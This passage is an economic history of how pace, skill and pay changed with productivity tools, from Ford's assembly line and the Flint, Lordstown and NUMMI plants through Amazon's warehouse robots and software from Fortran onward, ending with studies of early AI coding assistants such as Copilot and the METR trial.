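a day, where q is the chance that he leaves that day and T is the cost of training his replacement. They set T at $30, about a week's pay, and estimate that q fell by 0.52 percentage points after allowing for the recession of 1914. The saving is 16 cents a day, or about 6 percent of the extra $2.66. Sudden absences disrupted the line in ways that this sum leaves out, but the gap is large.

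Harder work probably explains more of the gain. Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines." Ford told a federal commission that the company made 15 percent more cars a day with 14 percent fewer workers. Each also worked an hour less a day, so output per hour of work rose by about 50 percent. Raff and Summers' regressions put the gain at 40 to 70 percent. The higher pay began within months of the chassis line, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each.

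Hourly pay for men who qualified rose from 26 to 62 cents, a much larger increase than the rise in output, so although they worked faster, this was not a speed-up.

Ford could afford the raise because he was far ahead of his rivals. In 1913 his company had 96 percent of the market for cars costing $600 or less, and its profit was 31 percent of sales. Other Detroit carmakers had lower profit margins and declined to match the raise. Raff and Summers think Ford was partly sharing these profits with workers who could now do a lot of damage by slowing down, since a delay at one point on a line holds up everyone after it.

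### Flint, 1936 to 1937

That arrangement ended during the Depression. In 1932 Ford cut daily pay by a third, to $4, and General Motors and Chrysler also cut pay. Meanwhile, production lines ran faster.

On 30 December 1936, General Motors workers in Flint, Michigan, stopped work at a car-body plant and stayed inside so the company could not replace them. After 44 days General Motors recognised their union, the United Auto Workers (UAW), according to the US National Archives' *United Auto Workers' sit-down strike*. By the end of 1937 the union had grown from 20,000 members to 400,000.

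In *Sit-Down*, the historian Sidney Fine reconstructed the strike from manuscript sources. *Moral Economy, Structural Leverage, and Organizational Efficacy* (Murray and Schwartz, 2015) reports that Fine and the labour historian Walter Galenson both named irregular work and the physical toll of the speed-up as the main grievances. Much of the evidence on pace is testimony. In American Heritage's *Shut The Goddam Plant!*, a worker says, "It takes your guts out, that line," and a wife describes her husband shaking in bed at night.

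It is harder to tell whether these workers were also poorer. Murray and Schwartz write that the workers earned less per year than before the crash, but the figures they cite conflict. Workers claimed to average about $800 in 1936. Fine estimated $1,200 to $1,300, slightly more than the $1,195 he gives for the years before 1929, when prices were also higher. His estimate was still about $200 less than a government agency thought a family of four needed, and General Motors employed 37,000 fewer hourly workers than before the crash.

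Conditions had been worse in 1931, when nobody occupied a plant. Murray and Schwartz attribute the delay to workers' sense of a fair bargain. Workers put up with hardship while the company was also suffering, but by 1936 its profits had nearly recovered, and they expected their own position to recover too.

### Lordstown, 1972

Thirty-five years later the same union had won good wages, but the pace of work was still a grievance. General Motors built its new small car, the Vega, at Lordstown, Ohio, with 26 welding robots and a line that could turn out 100 cars an hour, which gave each worker 36 seconds per car. The usual speed was 60 cars an hour, according to a March 1972 article in the New York Review of Books.

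In October 1971 a new management team took over the Lordstown plant, merged two workforces, laid off workers and gave those who remained extra tasks. The union said at least 750 people were laid off, while the company said about half that. Workers filed 5,000 grievances. They earned about $4.50 an hour plus benefits, and Time's *Sabotage at Lordstown* (1972) reported that money was not the issue.

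Cars came off the line with slit upholstery, dented bodies and missing bolts. When the 2,000 spaces in the repair lot filled up, the company stopped the line and sent people home without pay. Managers blamed sabotage. The union admitted to very few cases and said that nobody could finish the work in 36 seconds. Both explanations are plausible, since hurrying could explain a missing bolt but probably not a cut ignition wire. Some defects also came from the new machines, including automatic guns that sprayed paint onto windows.

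The New York Review of Books reported that the Lordstown plant was running at half its potential weekly capacity. That would put its effective speed at around 50 cars an hour, slower than an ordinary line, even though its line speed alone would have made it look like the most productive car plant in the country.

Workers struck in March 1972. Walter P. Reuther Library's *The 1972 Lordstown Strike* puts the cost to General Motors at about $150 million in lost sales. The settlement, reached within the month, largely restored the conditions of the previous year and ended the speed-up.

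### Does automation degrade work?

Lordstown had the most automated line in the industry, and many people at the time expected automation to make factory work more skilled. James Bright of Harvard Business School had tested that idea in *Automation and Management* (1958), a study of 13 highly mechanised American plants. He ranked machinery on 17 levels, from the bare hand to machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust themselves. As plants moved up the scale, operators at first needed more skill, because steering a power tool takes judgement, and then less, because the machine took over the steering.

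Harry Braverman, a coppersmith who became an editor and publisher, built on Bright's work in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers use machinery and time study to separate the planning of work from its execution, which leaves managers and engineers with the knowledge and everyone else with simplified jobs that are cheap to fill and easy to control. He thought this was happening in offices and shops as well as factories.

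Ford had answered an early form of this charge in *My Life and Work*. He denied that his company had taken skill out of work, and said it had put a higher skill into planning, management and tool building. In his foundry, about 5 percent of the men were skilled, and each of the others knew one operation that he could learn within two days. Ford and Braverman could agree on all of this, but they disagreed about whether it was good for the 95 percent.

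Braverman's critics accepted that many jobs had lost skill but doubted that work as a whole had. A factory can replace a machinist with two button-pushers while the wider economy hires more engineers and nurses. Employers also kept paying educated workers substantially more as their numbers grew, which is hard to explain if jobs needed less and less education. The management scholar Paul Adler argued in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* that even Marx's writings support a fairly optimistic view of the long-run trend in skill. In *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, Adler and Borys (1994) complained that large-sample studies had still not tested the central question. They matched measures of mechanisation to the characteristics of manufacturing jobs in the 1980 census.

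More recent evidence partly supports both sides. Kunst's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019) used occupational pay and employment data from more than 150 countries and found that manufacturing production jobs had been losing skill since the 1950s, although technology had favoured skilled workers overall. Someone who loses a skilled factory job and lacks the education for the new ones gains little from that overall trend.

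The labour historian Jason Resnikoff argues in *Labor's End* (2021) that American employers after the Second World War used the word "automation" for changes that often made people work harder, and that many union leaders accepted these changes because they believed machines would soon abolish drudgery. Lordstown fits his description well, since General Motors advertised the robots while adding tasks to the jobs that people still did.

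Resnikoff is mainly concerned with effort and Braverman mainly with skill, and fixing one problem can make the other worse. At Lordstown, managers justified some of the extra tasks as a cure for boredom. Union officials told Time that doing two jobs 30 times an hour instead of one job 60 times was a "con". They wanted more time to do the one simple job.

### Toyota and the NUMMI plant

The strongest evidence that fast work can also be good work comes from a former General Motors plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of unofficial strikes and absence rates of around 20 percent. In 1984 it reopened the plant with Toyota as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, and Toyota managed production. The UAW stayed, and about 85 percent of the first production workers had worked at the old plant.

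Womack, Jones and Roos compared it with two other plants in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990). The table gives their figures for 1987.

| Plant | Labour hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

Any worker at NUMMI could pull a cord to call for help, and if the team could not fix the problem in time, the line stopped. On a line that makes one car a minute, a fault that inspectors catch three hours later is already in 180 cars, but if a worker catches it at once, only one car needs repair. Supervisors then asked why the fault had happened, and asked why again about each answer, until they found a cause they could fix, such as a worn tool or a part that could be installed backwards. Less rework raised both productivity and quality.

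Teams also wrote the detailed instructions for their own jobs, a task that Ford had left to engineers. Workers had reason to share what they knew, because the company had promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. When sales slumped in 1987 and 1988, it kept everyone on and used the spare time for training. At Lordstown, by contrast, a worker who found a way to save ten seconds could expect another task or see a colleague laid off.

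The pace was hard, though. Adler reported in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) that workers had been busy for about 45 seconds of each minute at the old factory and were busy for about 57 at NUMMI, roughly a quarter more. Productivity had more than doubled, so most of the gain must have come from something other than the faster pace. The labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called the system "management by stress" in *Choosing Sides* (1988), and California's safety regulator cited the plant over strain injuries after a model change in 1993. Most workers still said in company surveys that they were satisfied.

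NUMMI was one plant, and people who had been out of work for two years may have been unusually willing to try something new. But MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, found a similar pattern in 62 car plants around the world. Plants that combined small stocks of parts with teamwork, training and pay linked to performance needed fewer labour hours per car and had fewer defects. Adopting one of these practices alone helped much less. NUMMI's promise of secure jobs lasted until Toyota closed the plant in 2010, the year after General Motors pulled out.

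### Paying by the unit

Toyota's methods rely on workers caring about defects. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a piece rate will make them care less, unless the employer can also measure quality.

Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) examines the effect of piece rates at Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite moved its installers, region by region, from hourly wages to a rate per windscreen, and guaranteed roughly their old pay to anyone who would have earned less under the new system. Lazear followed about 3,000 workers for 19 months and found that output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from a change in who worked there, since fast installers now had more reason to join and stay. Pay for a given worker rose by about 10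 percent, less than half as much as that worker's output.

Safelite also had a cheap way to protect quality. A badly fitted windscreen usually leaks or breaks soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it on his own time and pay for the new glass.

Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka studied a case without such a safeguard in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018). They offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and had quality checked separately. In more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers, quantity rose and quality fell, as the theory predicts. The effect was much stronger for workers on a flat wage than for those already on a piece rate, who had presumably been favouring quantity before the bonus.

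Piece rates do not always have this effect. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (2015), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List found that temporary workers on a piece rate could produce more and make fewer mistakes than workers on a fixed wage. They attribute this to workers taking the piece rate as a sign that the employer could check their work. If so, the benefit would probably fade once workers learned that nobody was checking.

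Experiments this short also can't show what happens when an employer changes the piece rate, as when Lowell's weavers had theirs cut twice within six months. Tire builders in Akron, Ohio, believed in the 1920s and 1930s that their companies would cut the rate if too many of them beat the expected pace, so they agreed on quotas and enforced them on one another. After a strike in 1936, the limit was 56 tires a shift.

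### Amazon's warehouse robots

Pickers, who collect items for orders, walked miles a day between shelves in Amazon's older warehouses. In the newer ones they stand still while robots bring the shelves to them. A New York Times report, which the blogger apicciano reposted in *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!*, says the robots raised each picker's rate from dozens of items an hour to hundreds. Amazon says it has hired hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers since the robots arrived. Some workers complain that the job is now extremely repetitive and physically taxing, while the company points to regular breaks and positive feedback.

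Much of the gain came from removing the walking, so a fivefold rise in picks does not mean five times the effort. But walking had also rested workers' arms and shoulders. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, notes that higher targets may have made strain injuries more likely.

The evidence on robots and warehouse injuries is mixed. Will Evans obtained internal records for 150 Amazon warehouses and reported in *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (2020) that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was about 50 percent higher in warehouses with robots. Amazon disputed his interpretation. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, tracked warehouses as they adopted robots and found that severe injuries fell by 40 percent while less severe ones rose by 77 percent. Robots may have prevented falls and collisions but added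 repetitive strain, which would explain this pattern. The second study is the better guide to the effect of robots because it followed warehouses through adoption, while Evans compared warehouses that may differ in many other ways.

The growth in hiring may not last. Del Rey cites an analysis showing that Amazon now employs fewer people per site than at any time in 16 years, partly because it has opened many small delivery depots. Leaked plans described automating about 75 percent of operations, which could let the company avoid hiring some 600,000 people. Amazon said the documents reflected the view of one team.

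Pay has risen, but far less than picking rates. Amazon introduced a $15 minimum wage for its American workers in 2018, and in 2024 said that its warehouse and transport staff would average more than $22 an hour. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period. Many employers of low-paid workers also raised wages sharply in 2021 and 2022, when staff were scarce, so the increase cannot be attributed to the robots.

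## Software before AI, 1957 to 2021

Amazon's robots eliminated the walking in a picker's job. Half a century earlier, a new kind of program had eliminated much of the clerical work in programming, and several similar changes followed before AI tools arrived.

### Fortran

Early programmers wrote out nearly every step for a particular machine, such as fetching a number, adding it to another and storing the result. In late 1953, John Backus of IBM proposed a way to avoid this work, mainly to save money. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus recalled that programming and debugging (finding and fixing errors) made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer, and that this share would rise as machines got cheaper.

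John Backus's team released Fortran for the IBM 704 in April 1957. Scientists could type something close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler translated each line into an average of about seven machine instructions. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) expected coding and debugging to shrink to less than a fifth of the work they had been. They gave the example of a programmer who, after a one-day course, spent four hours writing a program that he thought might have taken three days by hand. They warned that an example chosen by a system's makers is seldom a good measure of the system.

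Better evidence came a year later from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its costs. According to *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958), a working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with Fortran as by hand, and the finished programs ran at about the same speed. Programming and debugging usually made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem on a computer, so cutting that part to a quarter reduced the total by 38 to 56 percent. The company did not assign jobs at random, however, and its programmers may have kept the awkward ones for hand coding.

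By 1958, Fortran was producing more than half of the new instructions at some sixty computer centres. People also began programs that they would not otherwise have tried. One, which proved theorems in geometry, was expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions, and some people working on such projects thought it would be virtually impossible to write by hand.

### The "software crisis" of 1968

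Programmers still had plenty of work as coding became cheaper. In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists to Garmisch, West Germany, to discuss why large software projects kept going wrong. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records the discussions, largely in the participants' own words. One participant, d'Agapeyeff, said that a European computer manufacturer often had fewer than 50 software programmers in 1958 and probably had 1,000 to 2,000 by 1968. IBM's operating system OS/360 had taken at least 5,000 person-years of work. Another participant, Fraser, thought the industry was making great progress but demand was growing a good deal faster.

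This looks like a Jevons effect, though compilers were not the only cause. Europe had about 10,000 computers, and the number was growing by 25 to 50 percent a year. Each new machine needed programs, regardless of what they cost to write.

Some participants described a "software crisis" in which large systems arrived late, cost more than planned and failed in dangerous ways. Several blamed competition, which pushed manufacturers to promise new features before anyone knew how to build them. John Buxton said that customers could best show a system was bad by refusing to pay for it, but Bernard Galler replied that the typical user could not reject a major system from a large manufacturer. Computer buyers could see the faults, unlike buyers of cut-up stockings, who had trouble telling good work from bad, but they had no alternative.

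Others thought the pessimism was excessive. Hastings, who worked with many large OS/360 installations, said that people there were getting what they needed at much lower cost than before. Buxton himself estimated that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well, but he worried about the rest because they included systems such as air traffic control. Nobody offered figures showing that software had become worse since Fortran, so the meeting is better evidence about overambitious projects than about the quality of ordinary programs.

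### Software factories and Kraft's warning

Some companies responded by organising programming more like manufacturing. In 1969, Hitachi became the first to call a software facility a factory, according to Cusumano's *The Software Factory* (1992). Skilled programmers were scarce in Japan, and customers were complaining about defects. Managers collected data on how long each activity took, set standards for design and coding, and had people from outside a project review its designs. The share of projects that reached the quality department late fell from over 72 percent in 1970 to an average of about 12 percent between 1975 and 1985. Users reported 87 percent fewer defects per computer in 1983–84 than in 1978.

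System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, set up a shorter-lived American factory in Santa Monica in 1975–76, with about 200 programmers. Managers at customers' sites wrote the specifications, and separate groups designed, coded and tested the programs. The company said that all but one of about ten projects finished on time and within budget. But the site managers preferred to build their own software. When the specification for a Los Angeles police system took at least a year longer than planned, the factory's programmers ran short of work, and the company dispersed them.

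The American sociologist Philip Kraft saw such arrangements as a threat to programmers. In his magazine essay *Pushing Professionalism*, Kraft (1974) argued that managers were splitting the job into ranked sub-occupations so that they could supervise it, and were presenting the ranks as a career ladder. He thought programmers had largely resisted so far, because few managers could judge whether a program was any good. This also made it hard for managers to set the pace of work, as Ford's managers could by speeding up the assembly line.

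In his book *Programmers and Managers* (1977), Kraft was more pessimistic. He now believed that managers were succeeding in replacing skilled programmers with cheaper ones, much as Braverman had described for factories and offices. He argued that they did this mainly through structured programming, which limits programmers to a few standard patterns for ordering the steps of a program.

Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist and best-known advocate of structured programming, was scathing about Kraft's argument in *A book review* (1978). He complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence, and he could not believe that managers would discard experienced people when competence was so scarce. He argued that machines had taken over the clerical part of programming and left the difficult part, while customers were asking for more ambitious systems. Older, self-taught programmers might lose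 their jobs, he wrote, but because the work had become too hard for them. Dijkstra was defending his own method and worked for a computer manufacturer, but his complaint about evidence was fair.

Almost thirty years later, the software engineer Robert Glass reached a similar verdict in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM. Structured programming had given way to other methods, and software had become more complex instead of more routine. Glass conceded that managers had backed some of these methods to gain control over the work. Hitachi's factory supports this point, although its managers used their standards to raise the skills of average programmers without trying to prescribe every step.

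### Why faster coding had limits

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, divided the difficulties of software into two groups. Essential difficulties lie in working out what a program must do and how its many parts fit together, and accidental ones lie in expressing that design in a form a machine can run. He wrote that compilers had improved reliability and raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental difficulties, but that fewer of those remained.

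If a share a of the work is accidental and a tool reduces it to nothing, then

the job can become at most 1 / (1 − a) times as fast.

Speeding up the non-conceptual work could produce a tenfold gain only if that work took at least 90% of the time. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would limit the gain to less than twofold. He doubted that artificial intelligence would be a remedy, because the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it."

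The limit holds only if the tool does not change the conceptual work. Brooks also pointed out that clients do not know exactly what they want until they have tried a version of the software, and he recommended building quick prototypes for them. Cheaper code makes prototypes cheaper, so it can shorten the conceptual work as well.

His more radical suggestion was to buy software instead of building it. If n customers use the same program, he reasoned, its developers are in effect n times as productive. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s office machines cost $50,000, and their owners bought much cheaper standard packages and changed their payroll procedures to fit them.

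Most customers seem to have accepted the bargain. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, a retrospective on the Garmisch meetings, Randell (2018) judged that the package industry was very successful but that some large one-off systems still had the problems of 1968.

Open-source software took sharing further, because anyone may use and change its code without paying. A team that needs a database can install a free one instead of writing or buying one. Fleming (2023), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, considers open source a significant but hard-to-measure downward pressure on prices. Cloud services let firms rent computing power and software over the internet. Byrne and Corrado (2017), in *ICT Services and their Prices*, found that new technology increasingly reached businesses this way.

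Offshoring cuts costs by moving work to people on lower wages, without reducing the amount of work. By the early 2000s, Americans were worrying about losing programming jobs to India and Pakistan. In *Letting the computer boys take over* (2003), the historian Nathan Ensmenger treated this fear as part of a much longer dispute over who controls technical work.

### Output, prices, jobs and pay

To find out how these changes added up, Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, starts with the value of the software produced in the United States and removes the effect of price changes:

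developer productivity = (value of software output / price index) / number of software developers.

Bessen finds that real output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, a rate that doubles it in about 18 years. Real output is sales adjusted for price changes. If sales rise by 50 percent while prices fall by 10 percent, real output rises by 67 percent (1.5 / 0.9 = 1.67). If the number of developers also grows by 20 percent, output per developer rises by about 39 percent. Total real output grew by about 9.3 percent a year over the period, so the number of developers must have risen by roughly 5 percent a year.

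This calculation depends on the price index. The official American index for software fell by 1.6 percent a year between 2002 and 2022, while consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year. Statisticians can track the price of a packaged program, but a program written to order has no earlier price, so they estimate its price change largely from programmers' wages, adjusted for an estimate of how much more productive programmers have become. A productivity figure based on such an index therefore partly reflects that productivity estimate. More recent research suggests that software prices fell faster than the official index shows, in which case output and productivity also grew faster.

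Free code and foreign labour also distort measures of productivity. When developers install an open-source component instead of writing one, they finish the same product in fewer hours, and the gain is counted as their own. Offshoring looks like a productivity gain if the value of output includes code written abroad but the headcount leaves out the people who wrote it.

The American government's survey of employers distinguishes software developers, who design programs, from computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code. The table gives rounded figures, with median pay in 2021 dollars.

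| | 2000 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 640,000 | 1,360,000 |
| Computer programmers | 530,000 | 150,000 |
| Median pay, developers | $107,000 | $121,000 |
| Median pay, programmers | $90,000 | $93,000 |

Programmer jobs fell by more than two-thirds, while developer jobs more than doubled. That fits Brooks's view that design is the part of the work that lasts. Kraft correctly predicted that employers would separate design from coding, but the routine jobs he expected to multiply declined instead. Some of the shift is only a change of job title, however. The two groups together grew by about 30 percent, much less than developers alone. Since Bessen divides output by developers only, his figures probably overstate job growth and understate productivity growth. The year 2000 was also the height of the dot-com boom, so a later starting point would show faster growth.

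Over 21 years, developers' median pay rose by about 12 percent after inflation, and programmers' by about 3 percent. Both had started with pay well above most occupations. The survey leaves out shares and annual bonuses, which became a large part of pay at the biggest technology companies, so the best-paid developers gained more than these figures show. Even so, a typical developer's salary rose far more slowly than output per developer. In the model from the opening section, hiring grows strongly and pay rises modestly when many new people can enter a trade.

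Evidence on quality is much thinner. Hitachi's record covers one company and counts only the defects that users reported. Cusumano and Kemerer (1990), in *A Quantitative Analysis of U.S. and Japanese Practice and Performance*, compared 24 American software projects with 16 Japanese ones and found the Japanese teams did at least as well on productivity, defects and code reuse. Forty projects was a large sample for the field. No comparable data series runs from the 1950s to 2021.

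Dividing defects by the amount of code does not solve the problem, because a team can improve that ratio by writing longer programs. The amount of code is also a poor measure of output. At Garmisch, Harr gave figures for four programs from one telephone-exchange project. Programmers produced over 2,200 words of finished code per person-year on two of the supporting tools, but only 515 on the program that ran the exchange. Winters, Rivers and Virji point out that software firms still find it hard to say how much testing or better tools are worth.

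### Does the record apply to AI?

Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while the number of developers kept growing, so Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50 percent from AI would not create jobs too. His conclusion depends on why demand grew. If falling costs were the only reason, the price elasticity of demand for software would be about 2.3, and a 50 percent gain would raise employment by about 70 percent at a fixed wage. But between 2003 and 2022 people also bought smartphones, moved their shopping online and grew richer. If these changes would have raised software output by 6 percent a year at constant prices, the elasticity is only about 0.85. That would still account for the actual growth in developer jobs of about 5 percent a year, but a 50 percent gain from AI would then cut employment by about 6 percent.

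A 6 percent cut would not be mass unemployment, and a little over a year of growth at the old rate would reverse it. The danger is greater if the other sources of demand disappear, as they did for cloth. Bessen accepts that this could happen to software once people stop wanting new or better products, though he sees no sign of it yet.

The speed of a gain also matters. At 3.9 percent a year, a 50 percent gain takes between ten and eleven years, so customers have time to think of new uses and programmers have time to learn new skills. Fortran's saving was sudden and much larger, but programming was then a small trade, and its customers were buying computers as fast as manufacturers could make them.

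People also remained necessary at every stage. A compiler translates a program, but people still have to decide what the program should do and whether the result is what the client wanted. Bessen thinks people will still have to design and verify products in the near future, and says that employment could fall if software came to need no human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go further in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which divides knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone will not automate deciding or delivering.

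Brooks made a similar argument, but it now has to hold for coding agents, which he did not have in mind. They can propose a design, write tests and look for faults, all of which compilers left to people. If clients come to trust agents with those tasks, the work that protected developers for sixty years will shrink. Otherwise, the conceptual work will again limit how much faster products can be finished, and developers will spend more of their day checking code they did not write.

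## The first AI coding assistants, 2022 to mid-2025

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts most open-source projects, released GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, to the public in June 2022. Copilot ran on an OpenAI model and completed a few lines of code at a time. Chatbots that wrote whole functions on request soon followed, and by early 2025 some code editors included simple agents. Researchers tested all of these tools, but newer ones have since overtaken them, so the results come from an early stage of the technology.

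Most of the studies use one of two comparisons. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from having been given it. A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change in output among people who adopted the tool and subtracts the change among people who didn't. This gives the tool's effect only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without it. If adopters go from 10 commits a week to 14 while everyone else goes from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 2 commits a week. That estimate is too high if people adopted the tool because they had a busy month coming.

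### One program against the clock

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first controlled experiment. Three of its four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server (a program that answers browsers' requests for pages) in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of the programmers to use Copilot, and counted the job as finished when the code passed 12 automatic tests.

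Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The paper describes this as 55.8 percent faster, meaning that the job took 55.8 percent less time. In work per hour, Copilot users were more than twice as fast. The true time saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the averages leave out 10 people with Copilot and 15 without it.

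The task suited Copilot because it was short and self-contained, and the public code Copilot had learned from included plenty of similar servers. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. This is close to a piece rate, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that programmers paid this way will neglect whatever the 12 tests don't check. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality, which they thought Copilot could either raise or lower.

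Later trials mostly found smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial of 96 Google engineers in which those with AI were about 21 percent faster, though the margin of error was wide. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every extension to a broader population has found a smaller gain than Peng's experiment did. A similar gap appears outside software. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues reviewed studies of many kinds of work and found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, but 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, where people did their ordinary jobs.

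### Three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed field experiments that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on their own staff in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave a random group of developers access to Copilot before the rest. The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week, used as a proxy for completed tasks. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised that number by 26 percent.

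| Company | Developers | Trial estimate | Plausible range (95%) | Difference-in-differences estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | +2% to +53% | +8% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to +55% | +53% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to +138% | +2% |
| All three combined | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% | +6% |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly different from zero on its own. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft's result gets almost two-thirds of the weight and the manufacturer's only about 6 percent, even though the manufacturer had the most developers. The manufacturer's estimate was imprecise because everyone in the trial had access within weeks.

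The last column compares developers who had started using Copilot with those who had not, regardless of who had been randomly given it. By that comparison, Copilot would look very successful at Accenture and unsuccessful at the manufacturer, the reverse of the trial estimates. All four figures lie within the trials' plausible ranges, so chance could explain the gaps, but so could differences between developers who chose to adopt Copilot early and those who did not.

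The 26 percent is an estimate for people who used Copilot, and many who could have used it did not. At Microsoft only 8.5 percent of the developers who received an invitation signed up in the first two weeks, and it took reminder emails in February 2023 to raise that to 42.5 percent. The authors therefore had to scale up the difference between the groups:

effect of using Copilot = effect of being offered it / increase in use caused by the offer.

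During the first 29 weeks, the invited developers at Microsoft completed 3.9 percent more pull requests than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The invitation raised average use by only about 18 percentage points, so the estimated gain per user was 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22 percent. The 27 percent in the table comes from the same method over a longer period, with more weight on the weeks when use differed most between the two groups. Developers at Microsoft had been completing 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27 percent gain means one more about every four weeks.

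Newer staff seemed to benefit more. Microsoft developers who had joined more recently than the typical employee raised their output by 27 to 39 percent, depending on the measure used (pull requests, commits or builds, which are attempts to turn code into a program that runs). Longer-serving colleagues raised theirs by 8 to 13 percent. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, but they agree with Peng's finding that less experienced programmers gained most. If a tool helps beginners catch up, more people can do the work, and the model in the opening section predicts that their competition will hold down pay.

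The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved pull requests about 10 percent more often after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, builds rose by 92 percent while the share that succeeded fell by 17 percent, which suggests that some developers were accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff removed 42 percent of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial, with a very wide margin of error, shows 39 percent fewer pull requests with Copilot. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26 to 21 percent.

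### More coding, less managing

An assistant that speeds up coding can also change how programmers divide their time. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied this among maintainers, the people who run open-source projects and decide which changes to accept. GitHub, which helped to fund the research, gave maintainers free access to Copilot if their projects ranked high enough on a secret list. The researchers compared maintainers just inside the cut-off with those just outside it, a method called regression discontinuity, and used difference-in-differences as a cross-check. The two groups are probably much alike, so comparing them comes close to a randomised trial.

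"Generative AI and the Nature of Work" followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024 and classified what each did on GitHub. In the first year, coding made up 44 percent of the average maintainer's recorded actions in the main sample of about 50,000. Project management, which includes sorting bug reports and reviewing other people's pull requests, made up 37 percent. Free access to Copilot shifted maintainers' activity from project management toward coding, and the effect lasted for the full two years. Maintainers also worked more on their own and explored more new projects. The shift was larger among less able developers.

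Maintainers may do as much management as before even if it makes up a smaller share of their work. Suppose 44 of a maintainer's 100 actions are coding and 37 are management. If Copilot helps her make 60 coding contributions and nothing else changes, her 37 management actions fall from 37 to 32 percent of the total. The paper presents the shift as a benefit, because maintainers often complain that running a project leaves them little time to program. But if maintainers did spend less time on other people's pull requests, contributors would have waited longer for a review or received a more cursory one.

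### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Between February and June 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid them $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and a computer then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Because the programmers listed the jobs first, they could not make themselves look more productive by splitting a job in two.

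The 246 jobs took two hours on average, and developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chatbot and a simple agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Jobs took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent.

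Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers, reading them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects averaged over a million lines and relied on conventions that nobody had written down. Some developers said that AI made the work less tiring, which might be why it felt quicker.

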